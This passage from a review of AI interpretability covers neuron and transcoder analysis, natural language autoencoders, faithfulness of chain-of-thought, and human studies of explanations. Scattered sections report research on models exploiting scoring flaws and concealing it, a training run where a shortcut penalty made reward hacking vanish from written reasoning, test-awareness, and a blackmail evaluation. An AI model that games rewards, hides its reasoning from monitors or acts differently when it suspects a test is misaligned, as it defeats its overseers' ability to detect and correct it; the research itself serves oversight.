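The penalty on active features can also make a transcoder learn the wrong mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows this in a small artificial network whose true circuit is known. The transcoder matched the network's behaviour but replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps.

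For example, suppose a model activates "Texas" at one layer and uses it to activate "Austin" at a later one. Describing both steps takes two active features, but a single early "Dallas" feature can contribute to both layers, so the penalty on active features favours it. The two descriptions give the same answer as long as "Texas" and "Austin" occur together. But if an engineer replaces "Texas" with "California" between the two layers, the original model answers "Sacramento" while the transcoder's version still answers "Austin".

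This tendency removes steps, so it gives little reason to doubt the two-step path that Lindsey and colleagues found. The direct path from Dallas to Austin in the same graph is more doubtful, because the transcoder could have partly created it. Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of such proxies as an open problem in the field.

### Are single neurons readable after all?

Several results in 2026 challenged the view that researchers need a second network. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, published in January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, and used neurons to trace circuits.

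In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition. Much of it came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network whose last layer had almost no readable neurons. Cammarata attributes this to the network's design and weak interpretability tools, and reports that with later design improvements, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata presents all this as a working hypothesis.

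In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking program and a question about the author of a Gospel. In both cases, the neuron promotes the word "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

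Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the neurons they tested were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when strongly active, but noticeably harder when the test included weaker activations.

If neurons are readable, an MLP can be explained without a surrogate such as a transcoder. An MLP's output is a sum, y = Σ nᵢwᵢ (plus a constant in some models), where nᵢ is neuron i's activation and wᵢ is a fixed list of numbers for that neuron. The sum is exact and uses only parts of the original model, so there is no reconstruction error and no risk that a surrogate has learned a different mechanism. Attention would still need a separate explanation, and someone would still have to describe each neuron in words.

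The sum also has far too many terms to read, and leaving some out brings back an error. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons for each token in each layer of one model, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai, allowed the same rise in loss and tested 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold. Even if every neuron has a clear meaning, a complete explanation therefore gets longer as these models grow.

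Some uses don't need a complete explanation. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to understand models fully to work that can help with safety sooner, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Shone and Dunlap tested neurons for this kind of work in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), and found that they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models. Neurons also generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

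## What changes when an agent's internal state or reasoning is put into words?

Researchers who explain a network with features or neurons still have to describe each one in words. Newer methods skip that step and turn a whole activation into a short passage of text. Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act. Text is easier to read than lists of numbers, but it can include claims that nobody has checked, such as claims about why the agent chose an action.

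### Labelling features

A person or a language model labels a feature by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly and writing down what they have in common. Researchers then score the label by how well it predicts where the feature is active in other text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) traces the automated version to OpenAI's 2023 work on GPT-2 neurons. The OpenAI researchers warned that the score cannot distinguish a label that describes what a neuron does from one that describes something correlated with it.

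Suppose a feature in a Pong network responds to the height of the opponent's paddle, and an analyst mislabels it "the ball is high". The label would still predict the feature's activity almost perfectly, because the opponent's paddle follows the ball. Even the correct label, "the opponent's paddle is high", would not show whether the agent uses the feature to choose its move. To find out, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the agent acts differently. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) notes that Huang and colleagues ran causal tests on neuron labels in 2023 and found high error rates and little causal effect.

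### How natural language autoencoders work

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method, developed at Anthropic, for describing an activation without labelling any features. The method uses two more copies of the language model under study. The *activation verbalizer* receives an activation and writes a description of it. The *activation reconstructor* receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.

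A language model normally converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it. The verbalizer's prompt contains a placeholder token, and the researchers replace its numbers with the activation h. The verbalizer then writes a description z, usually four or five short snippets. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z and produces an estimate ĥ. Training minimises the average of

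‖h − ĥ‖²,

the squared distance between the original activation and the estimate.

The reconstructor can learn from the reconstruction error through small adjustments, but the verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning because swapping one word for another is not a small adjustment. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each earns a reward of −‖h − ĥ‖². If two descriptions lead to errors of 0.3 and 0.5, training makes the first more likely, whether or not it is true.

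This objective doesn't require readable text, and in early experiments some runs produced garbled descriptions even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore added a *warm start*. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries.

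During reinforcement learning, a KL divergence penalty also keeps the verbalizer's word probabilities close to those it had after the warm start. A description in a private code might improve the reconstruction but would receive a larger penalty. The descriptions are therefore readable because of this penalty and Claude's summaries, which are themselves guesses about what a model might be representing.

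### What the reconstruction score measures

Researchers report reconstruction quality as the *fraction of variance explained*, which is one minus the previous section's fraction of variance unexplained. The warm start typically gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

A score of 0.7 means that the squared error is 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor always output the average activation. It does not mean that 70% of the statements are true, or that the text covers 70% of the reasons for an action, since the missing part of the activation may be the part that led to the action.

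Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizer's descriptions became more informative during training, but the share of false claims about the input text stayed roughly the same. For example, the verbalizer described a passage about Korean historical records by naming a particular chronicle that the passage did not mention. Researchers call such inventions *confabulations*. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about names, quotations and other details. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

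These checks work because anyone can compare a claim about the input with the input itself. Claims about what the model plans or believes are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that the verbalizer is a full language model, so it could infer things that the activation does not contain. They advise reading the descriptions for themes and confirming any finding with another method.

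### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

Researchers can confirm a finding by editing the description and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The verbalizer's description already mentioned a rabbit several times at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

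The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words such as "carrot", which became "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other to get a direction Δ. They then added this direction to the model's real activation h at the line break:

h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the change. At sufficient strength, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked about half the time, and some of the other results were odd, such as a line about a mouse in the house of a cat.

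The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the edit might have just made the model more likely to write that word. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked the model for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. They changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the verbalizer's description and applied the resulting direction at a single token of the prompt. This made the model give odd numbers more often than applying a random direction did.

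This edit contained no instruction to choose an odd number, so it is better evidence that the description had captured something the model used. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

The method has also helped explain how an agent uses tools. In one test, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and relied on that result. An attribution graph, made independently of the verbalizer, supported this account.

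### Can a description identify a state without explaining it?

Šekrst and Geld object that the reconstruction score rewards a description for identifying an activation, not for explaining what the activation does. They imagine a description that combines a list of words on which a state is active, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", with a claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, replacing the claim with one that the model is estimating the reader's social class would not change the score.

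Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, although the pattern was noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that all the deleted claims were about the input text. Deleting false claims related to the text also did more harm than deleting unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness to the activation rather than truth.

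The steering experiments are harder to reconcile with this objection. If the word "rewarded" had nothing to do with how the model chose its number, changing it to "penalized" would probably not move the choice in the expected direction. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited word refers to a state that plays a causal role. They point out that this state could still be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs, because all three could respond to the edit in the same way.

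They also note that the evidence comes from the model's behaviour after the edit, not from the reconstruction score. The experiments therefore give some reason to trust the edited words, but a typical description contains many other claims that nobody has tested this way. Šekrst and Geld suggest making such tests routine. An auditor would edit one claim at a time and mark it as unverified if the reconstruction did not change. If it did change, the auditor would use the difference between the two reconstructions to steer the model and check the result.

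Even this test may not establish what a state means. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that descriptions suggested Claude was aware of being tested on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, against less than 1% of conversations with real users. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that this measure generally fell when they made test prompts more realistic and rose when they steered the model towards awareness of testing. Šekrst and Geld respond that a state that only tracked how artificial a prompt looked would change in the same way. The distinction matters because an agent that recognises a test may behave differently once it is deployed, which may not be true of one that has only registered an unusual format.

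### How much do the descriptions invent?

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the usefulness and accuracy of descriptions of activations separately. One language-model judge saw only the description and answered questions about the original text or the model's behaviour. Another compared each claim in the description with the text. For the four open models for which Anthropic had released autoencoders, the first judge classified the text correctly 79% to 86% of the time, but the text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims.

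One passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave three other names, including "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but their surnames resemble the real one, so they may still have helped the reconstructor.

When Lek and colleagues trained new autoencoders for three models, unsupported claims and writing errors increased as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw a flat rate in Claude. The judge checked claims only against the text, so it could count a correct claim about something the model had inferred as unsupported. It could also miss a false claim about the model's reasoning if the text happened to support it.

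Lek and colleagues also cite an experiment on the warm start, in which researchers had Claude write deliberately false summaries. The autoencoder that started from them reached a reconstruction score of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one that started from normal summaries. Yet a judge found only 0.7% of the first autoencoder's claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the second. One likely reason the reconstruction score stayed high is that even the false summaries usually quoted the end of the text correctly. An autoencoder that started from only the part of each summary about the last token scored 0.67.

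### A reward that depends on more than the average

Lek and colleagues also point out that the reconstruction reward can fail to credit useful information. Suppose an activation has length 1 and is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and a description narrows this to "right or left". If the reconstructor guesses that the activation points right, its squared error is 0 if the activation does point right and 4 if it points left, for an average of 2. Without the description, the same guess has errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2 across the four directions, which also average 2. The description rules out half the possibilities without increasing the reward.

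Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a copy of the activation with random noise added, which it must remove. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the description "right or left" now helps by ruling out up. Training rewards the verbalizer across many levels of noise. This table gives the share of claims that the text contradicted or did not support.

| Model under study | Anthropic's released version | Retrained by the standard method | Flow-NLA |
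|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | None released | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA reduced unsupported claims without making the descriptions much less useful for classifying the text, as accuracy differed from that of the retrained versions by less than one percentage point. But most claims were still unsupported, and the new reward does not require them to be true either.

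### Which claims does the reconstruction depend on?

Dingeto tested individual claims by replacing each one with a false alternative and measuring how much the reconstruction worsened. Of 1,517 specific claims from the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, only about 2% detectably affected the reconstruction. Paraphrasing the text did little harm to the reconstruction, but masking the content words made it much worse, so the text's general subject seems to account for most of the reconstruction score.

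The 2% figure is a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. In a control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But Dingeto found that a *probe*, a simple linear model trained to read information from activations, recovered specific facts much less accurately than the general subject, so many of the details may never have been in the activation.

In artificial tasks where the true content of every activation was known, Dingeto found that the verbalizer and the reconstructor developed *private codes*. The verbalizer used false words that the reconstructor had learned to interpret, as if two people had agreed that "Tuesday" meant "the battery is low". A separately trained reconstructor could make little use of these words, which showed that the code was specific to the original pair.

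Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing, reordering and translating descriptions into French, and the reconstruction score fell only slightly. This is good evidence against codes that rely on exact wording or word order, but weaker evidence against codes like Dingeto's, since a translation of "Tuesday" could carry the same hidden meaning.

Dingeto's remedy is to change the model under study instead of the verbalizer. While the model trains, small linear predictors try to read chosen facts from its activations, and their errors count as part of the model's own training loss:

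total loss = language-modelling loss + w × prediction loss,

where w sets how much the predictors matter. In a small language model called Pythia-160M, this raised the share of context words that a new verbalizer stated correctly from 6% to about 45%. A new probe could also check the verbalizer's claims. It ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training.

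Engineers have to choose the facts in advance and train the model this way, so the method can't help with an agent they can't retrain. It also shows only what an activation stores. When Dingeto altered the stored content, the model's behaviour barely changed, so a checked claim may still be irrelevant to the decision.

### Fewer errors or vaguer text

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) rewarded the verbalizer for true claims and penalised false ones. When they did this throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims, partly because its descriptions became vaguer. For a text about a Korean language programme, the standard verbalizer invented links to two American universities. The verbalizer trained for accuracy described an "academic event or presentation announcement" involving Korean language or culture, which is harder to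 fault but less informative.

They got a better balance by applying the reward only in a short final phase. A broader set of changes, which included giving the verbalizer access to activations from many layers and earlier positions, improved results on most of their tests.

Results on every test improved over the first 100 training steps, but some then declined even though reconstruction kept improving. For example, the descriptions became less likely to name a plausible method behind the model's answer to a mathematics problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details useful for reconstruction may have displaced details useful to an auditor.

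### Do the descriptions help people understand behaviour?

A description of an agent's internal state may just repeat what a reader could learn from the input. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested earlier verbalizers on questions about a text's features and found that a language model given only the text did as well or better.

Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge writers' ages and native languages, and when a book was written. With almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The activations therefore contained information that the model did not use when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so the advantage of using descriptions depends on which model is reading.

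Descriptions have also helped auditors find hidden motives. In a test Anthropic describes, researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in how it was scored and to conceal this. Automated auditors without access to the training data uncovered the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts when they could use the autoencoder, and in less than 3% when they could not.

Predicting what will change an agent's behaviour has proved harder. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that finds unexpected behaviour in language models and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's input names, "max" and "min", caused most of these errors. When the system renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30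 responses.

The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked it whether the edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions did not improve with access to a natural language autoencoder, sparse autoencoder features, or *activation oracles*, which are models that answer questions about an activation. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

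This is roughly what one would expect from Šekrst and Geld's objection, but there is another possible reason. Bazzani and Mossing found that none of their improvements helped show whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and they suggest that activations may carry little information about what the model would have done without the hint. If so, a better verbalizer could not show whether the hint caused the answer.

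### When the agent writes its own explanation

People also give reasons that do not match their choices. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment by Johansson and colleagues (2005) in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The researchers secretly swapped some photographs and asked participants to explain their choices. Many did not notice the swap and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. The researchers could detect this because they had recorded the original choice.

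A language-model agent often writes out its reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before it acts. This text can affect what the agent decides, because it becomes part of the model's input as the model continues. People also read the text as an explanation of the decision, but it may include steps that had no effect and leave out factors that did.

In 2023, researchers began systematically testing whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answer. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and the final answer often stayed the same. Turpin and colleagues put biasing hints in the prompt, and models followed the hints without mentioning them.

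Hint tests have since become the standard method. Researchers ask the same question with and without a hint. If the answer changes to match the hint, they check whether the reasoning acknowledges it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews several of these experiments. In one, three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, though the test covered only hints that appealed to a user's opinion. In another, Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but less than 2% of helpful ones. With equal numbers of each, the average would be about 48%, far from either rate.

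The result also depends on how researchers decide that a text has acknowledged a hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) examines this problem. Good results on hint tests may not carry over to ordinary behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method by Hase and Potts (2026) that gained 35 percentage points in a hint test but only 2 on a more general set of questions. When Karvonen's group ran their own system on reasoning models, they found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even when the reasoning was visible.

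Training models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour was more successful. The trained models improved substantially on new cases, including hint tests not used in training. An explanation in this form is easy to check, because someone can make the edit and see what happens.

### Training pressure on written reasoning

Training can also change what an agent writes without making it behave better. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for exploiting shortcuts (earning a high score without doing the task properly) affected the written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the main results.

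Over the run, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by related terms in the model's reasoning, fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs reliably track the number of shortcuts, the model took about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts at the end as at the start. Someone who monitored only the terms in its reasoning would have concluded that it was becoming more honest.

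In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore the most likely cause of the decline, although the evidence comes from a single pair of runs.

### Is unfaithful reasoning still useful?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argued in August 2025 that reasoning text may be highly informative even when it is unfaithful. One reason is that the hints in hint tests are unusually easy to follow without writing anything down, because a model can do so in one step. But a task with many dependent steps may force an agent to use the text as working memory, which would make it harder to leave out a plan to deceive someone over a long task.

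Written reasoning can also reveal things that activation descriptions miss. In a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer, the model wrote that it might be in a test more often than the verbalizer detected signs of this suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, but the suspicion was missing even from descriptions of tokens next to where the model wrote it.

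Google's figures can illustrate how useful an imperfect record is. Suppose an agent takes a shortcut in 10% of its runs and never reports one it didn't take. If it omits about 11.2% of its shortcuts from its reasoning, a run with no mention of one has about a 1.2% chance of containing one. If it omits about 36.4%, the chance rises to about 3.9%. Reading the reasoning is still much better than relying on the original 10%, but the remaining risk is more than three times as high in the second case.

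## What do people take from an explanation of an agent?

A true explanation can leave its reader with a false belief. Suppose an engineer tells a warehouse manager that the delivery robot recharges whenever its battery is below level 4. That is exactly how the robot decides. But the manager may assume that someone chose the threshold to be safe, and conclude that the robot never runs flat. The robot keeps working at level 4 even when the charger is too far away to reach.

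Some researchers test whether people find an explanation satisfying, some whether people can predict what the agent will do, and others whether people make better decisions. The manager could like the engineer's explanation and correctly predict when the robot will recharge, yet still fail to step in when its battery is about to run out.

### What a preference shows

Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining by Imitating*, asked clinicians which descriptions of how doctors make decisions they preferred. A method called INTERPOLE used records of 1,737 patients from an Alzheimer's disease database to infer how likely the doctors thought it was that each patient had normal function, mild impairment or dementia. It also inferred decision boundaries, the points at which a change in these beliefs would lead a doctor to order a brain scan.

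Nine clinicians from four countries looked at the results, and all nine preferred a chart of the inferred beliefs over time to the raw history of tests and results. Seven preferred the decision boundaries to a reward function, which describes what the doctors seem to be trying to achieve. The second finding is weak evidence, because if clinicians had no preference, at least seven of nine would still choose the boundaries about 9% of the time.

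Neither result shows that the descriptions are true, since the database doesn't record what the doctors believed. In a simulation where the researchers knew the answer, INTERPOLE and a rival method both reproduced the behaviour of a doctor with biased beliefs. INTERPOLE correctly inferred that this doctor had to be about 90% sure before declaring a patient healthy, while the rival method's estimate was about 70%. A clinician could find either figure plausible. Hüyük and colleagues do not claim to have found the doctors' real intentions. Their survey also did not test whether the charts helped clinicians predict or improve a decision.

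### Can people tell what an agent is trying to do?

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested understanding directly. They trained agents to play the maze game Ms. Pacman with four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. They then showed 100 people a moment from the game with an explanation of an agent's decision, and asked which goal the agent had. Each person answered four questions for each type of explanation. Someone guessing would be right 25% of the time on average.

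| Explanation | Correct answers | How well people felt they understood (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent acting in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Written description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Heat map of what influenced the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the written description almost as well as the video, but it barely helped them identify the agent's goal. When they were "very confident" in an answer based on the written description, they were right only 20.8% of the time. The reward forecast had the lowest rating but the second-highest accuracy. Most of its advantage came from the agent that was trying to lose a life, which people could recognise simply because its rewards were negative.

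With the heat map, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people consider important for a given goal may differ from those the network uses. As in Pong, viewers could supply the wrong reason even when a heat map correctly showed what influenced the agent.

The heat map and the written description cover only the next action, so they might do better if participants were tested on predicting that action. The survey also had no attention checks after the introduction, and several participants said the task or the explanations were confusing.

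Qian and colleagues fitted decision trees and other simple models to game-playing agents. They showed 50 people a decision tree and four situations from MsPacman, and asked which action the tree would choose. Participants then rated their trust in it. The researchers conclude that their method preserves human comprehension and trust, but they tested only one tree and did not compare it with another kind of explanation.

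The tree's inputs were also obscure, such as "Feature 2 = 6909.615", so people could follow the tree correctly without understanding the play. The study scored answers against the tree rather than the agent it imitates, so the scores don't reflect errors that arise where the two differ. For example, if people predict a tree correctly in 90% of situations and the tree matches the agent in 80%, they may be right about the agent in as few as 70%.

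### Reading a language model's reasoning

Written reasoning is easier to read than a tree of unnamed features, but people may still misjudge how a model uses it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this with two reasoning models solving school mathematics problems. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time from a model's reasoning and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence changed in meaning, it depended on the deleted one. They then gave 80 people 50 questions, each asking which of four earlier sentences a later sentence depended on.

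In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model restated these facts and later wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters." Deleting the restatement made no real difference to that later sentence, though a reader might expect the sentence to depend on it. The sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."

Participants answered 29% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Taking longer didn't help. On half the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time.

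The test identifies sentences that the model needed, which may differ from those it used. The model could still find the length of the sprint in the original question, so deleting the restatement might change nothing even if the model normally used both. People may therefore understand where a fact came from better than their scores suggest. But the scores show that they are bad at predicting what would happen if a sentence were deleted.

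Better presentation can make these records easier to follow, though it can't reveal a cause that the record leaves out. In *ReTrace*, Felder (2025) found that people understood a model's reasoning more accurately, and with less perceived effort, from interactive charts than from raw text. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) found, in a study of 20 people, that a visual display of coding agents' work helped them understand what had happened and locate errors, compared with ordinary logs.

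### A reasonable process with a wrong answer

Agents that use tools produce long records, and few people read them in full. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which seventeen developers described their oversight as spot-checking and rules of thumb. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), some people who examined models' reasoning checked the initial plan, some checked the key assumptions, and some looked for signs of trouble such as repetition.

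*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve people, of an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer, most often because the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three participants noticed.

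In the second study, participants used different summaries to judge an agent's finished answers. They recognized wrong answers in 39% of cases with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. An accurate flowchart can still encourage this mistake, because an agent can carry out a sensible plan badly. However, each kind of summary came with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may account for part of the gap.

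The third study used a new interface developed from the checklist. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were also about 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is a reason not to judge an explanation by how confident it makes people.

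### Gist and verbatim detail

*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses *fuzzy-trace theory* to explain what people retain from an explanation. According to this theory, people store information in two forms at once: the *verbatim* details and the *gist*, which is what the information means to them. They prefer to decide using the least precise form that still distinguishes their options.

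For example, a system might advise a doctor not to prescribe antibiotics because the chance of a bacterial infection is only 5% to 10%. A detailed account would list the patient's symptoms, the weight the system gives each one, and the calculation. The gist is that antibiotics almost certainly won't help and could cause side effects. Broniatowski calls the detailed account an "explanation" and the gist an "interpretation", which is almost the reverse of how Rosenfeld and Richardson use the words.

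Getting the right gist often takes background knowledge. In another of the report's examples, one program for detecting malicious accounts is right 52.4% of the time and another 26.7%. A novice would choose the first, but an expert would see that, with two equally common categories, the first is hardly better than tossing a coin, and that reversing the second's answers would make it right 73.3% of the time.

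A selective explanation can give readers a gist they could not work out themselves, but its omissions can also mislead them. "The robot recharges before its battery gets too low" is good enough for a manager whose charger is always near, because the robot then never runs flat, but it would mislead a manager who is about to move the charger to the far end of the building. The writer therefore has to know what the reader will use the explanation to decide.

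### The value of an explanation

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, define the value of an explanation by how much it can improve a particular decision. They start with the best average result that anyone could achieve with some information V:

R(V) = E_v [max_a E(u(a, s) | v)].

Here v is what the person learns from V, a is an action, s is the true situation, and u(a, s) is the payoff from that action in that situation. For each v, an ideal decision-maker works out how likely each situation is and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. R(V) is the average of those payoffs. With no information, the best result is R(∅) = max_a E(u(a, s)), and the value of the information is

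Δ = R(V) − R(∅).

Suppose an operator sees the delivery robot set off with a parcel instead of recharging. Its battery must be between levels 4 and 9, and the charger may be near or far, which gives 12 equally likely cases. The robot will run flat in only one of them, at level 4 with the charger far away. A prompt delivery earns 10 points, a delivery delayed by a forced recharge earns 8, and a robot that runs flat earns 0.

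| What the operator knows | Best plan | Total over the 12 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reading | Never step in | 110 |
| Battery level | Step in at level 4 | 116 |
| Battery level and distance | Step in at level 4 if the charger is far | 118 |

Knowing both readings is worth 8 points over the 12 cases, or Δ = 0.67 per delivery. But if operators already step in at level 4, an explanation can add at most 2 points. Guo and colleagues call this remaining gain the *human-complementary value*. The *behavioural value* is the improvement when people receive the explanation, and measuring it takes an experiment.

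They used these measures to reanalyse two earlier studies. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Heat maps of the words that influenced a model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and examples of similar reviews raised it by 8. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. One reason for the difference is that people were poor at spotting fake reviews on their own, so they had more room to improve. In the second study, the explanations contained little useful information that people's own judgements lacked.

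Heat maps that highlighted random words also improved people's detection of fake reviews, by 7 points. Random highlights can't show which words influenced the model, so better decisions are not evidence that people understood the model.

### When one source is better for every decision

The value of information depends on the payoffs, which may be unknown or differ between users. The statistician David Blackwell found a way to compare some sources of information without knowing the payoffs. By his definition, one source is at least as informative as another if an ideal decision-maker could do at least as well with the first in every possible decision.

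One source is at least as informative as another whenever someone could produce the second from the first by discarding details or adding random errors. For example, an exact battery reading is at least as informative as a light that comes on below level 4, because anyone with the reading can work out whether the light is on.

Often, neither of two sources of information is better for every decision. A battery reading carries more bits than the distance to the charger and is better for deciding when to replace a battery, but the distance is better for deciding where to put another charger. Similarly, one explanation can be better than another for a user but worse for an engineer.

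### Why an explanation can help without adding information

Guo and colleagues use Blackwell's result to prove that many explanations are worthless to an ideal user. If software calculates an explanation from a model's input and output, someone who already has both could calculate it too, so it cannot improve that person's best possible decision. The data processing inequality follows from the same reasoning.

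Suppose the robot's control panel shows the battery level and the distance to the charger, and also displays the warning "The robot ignores distance and may run flat" when the battery is at 4 and the charger is far away. An ideal operator would score 118 with or without the warning. But an operator who is too busy to check the readings never steps in and scores 110. If this operator acts on the warning, the score rises to 118, even though the panel already showed everything in the warning.

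The proof assumes that the ideal user already knows how the readings relate to what will happen. Real operators may not know that the robot ignores distance, so they could also learn this from the warning instead of having to discover it from the robot's failures.

Guo and colleagues describe several ways people fall short of the ideal. Some misread complicated data, and an explanation can give them a simpler clue to the same facts. Others know the odds but choose badly under time pressure, and an explanation can help them judge when to rely on a model's recommendation. Someone who knows nothing about the task or the model's record has no basis for judging an explanation, so the explanation would have to include the probability that the model is right.

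## Why can one behaviour support several incompatible interpretations?

Even when people understand an explanation of an agent correctly, a different explanation may fit the agent's behaviour equally well. Suppose a Pong agent moves its paddle to the height

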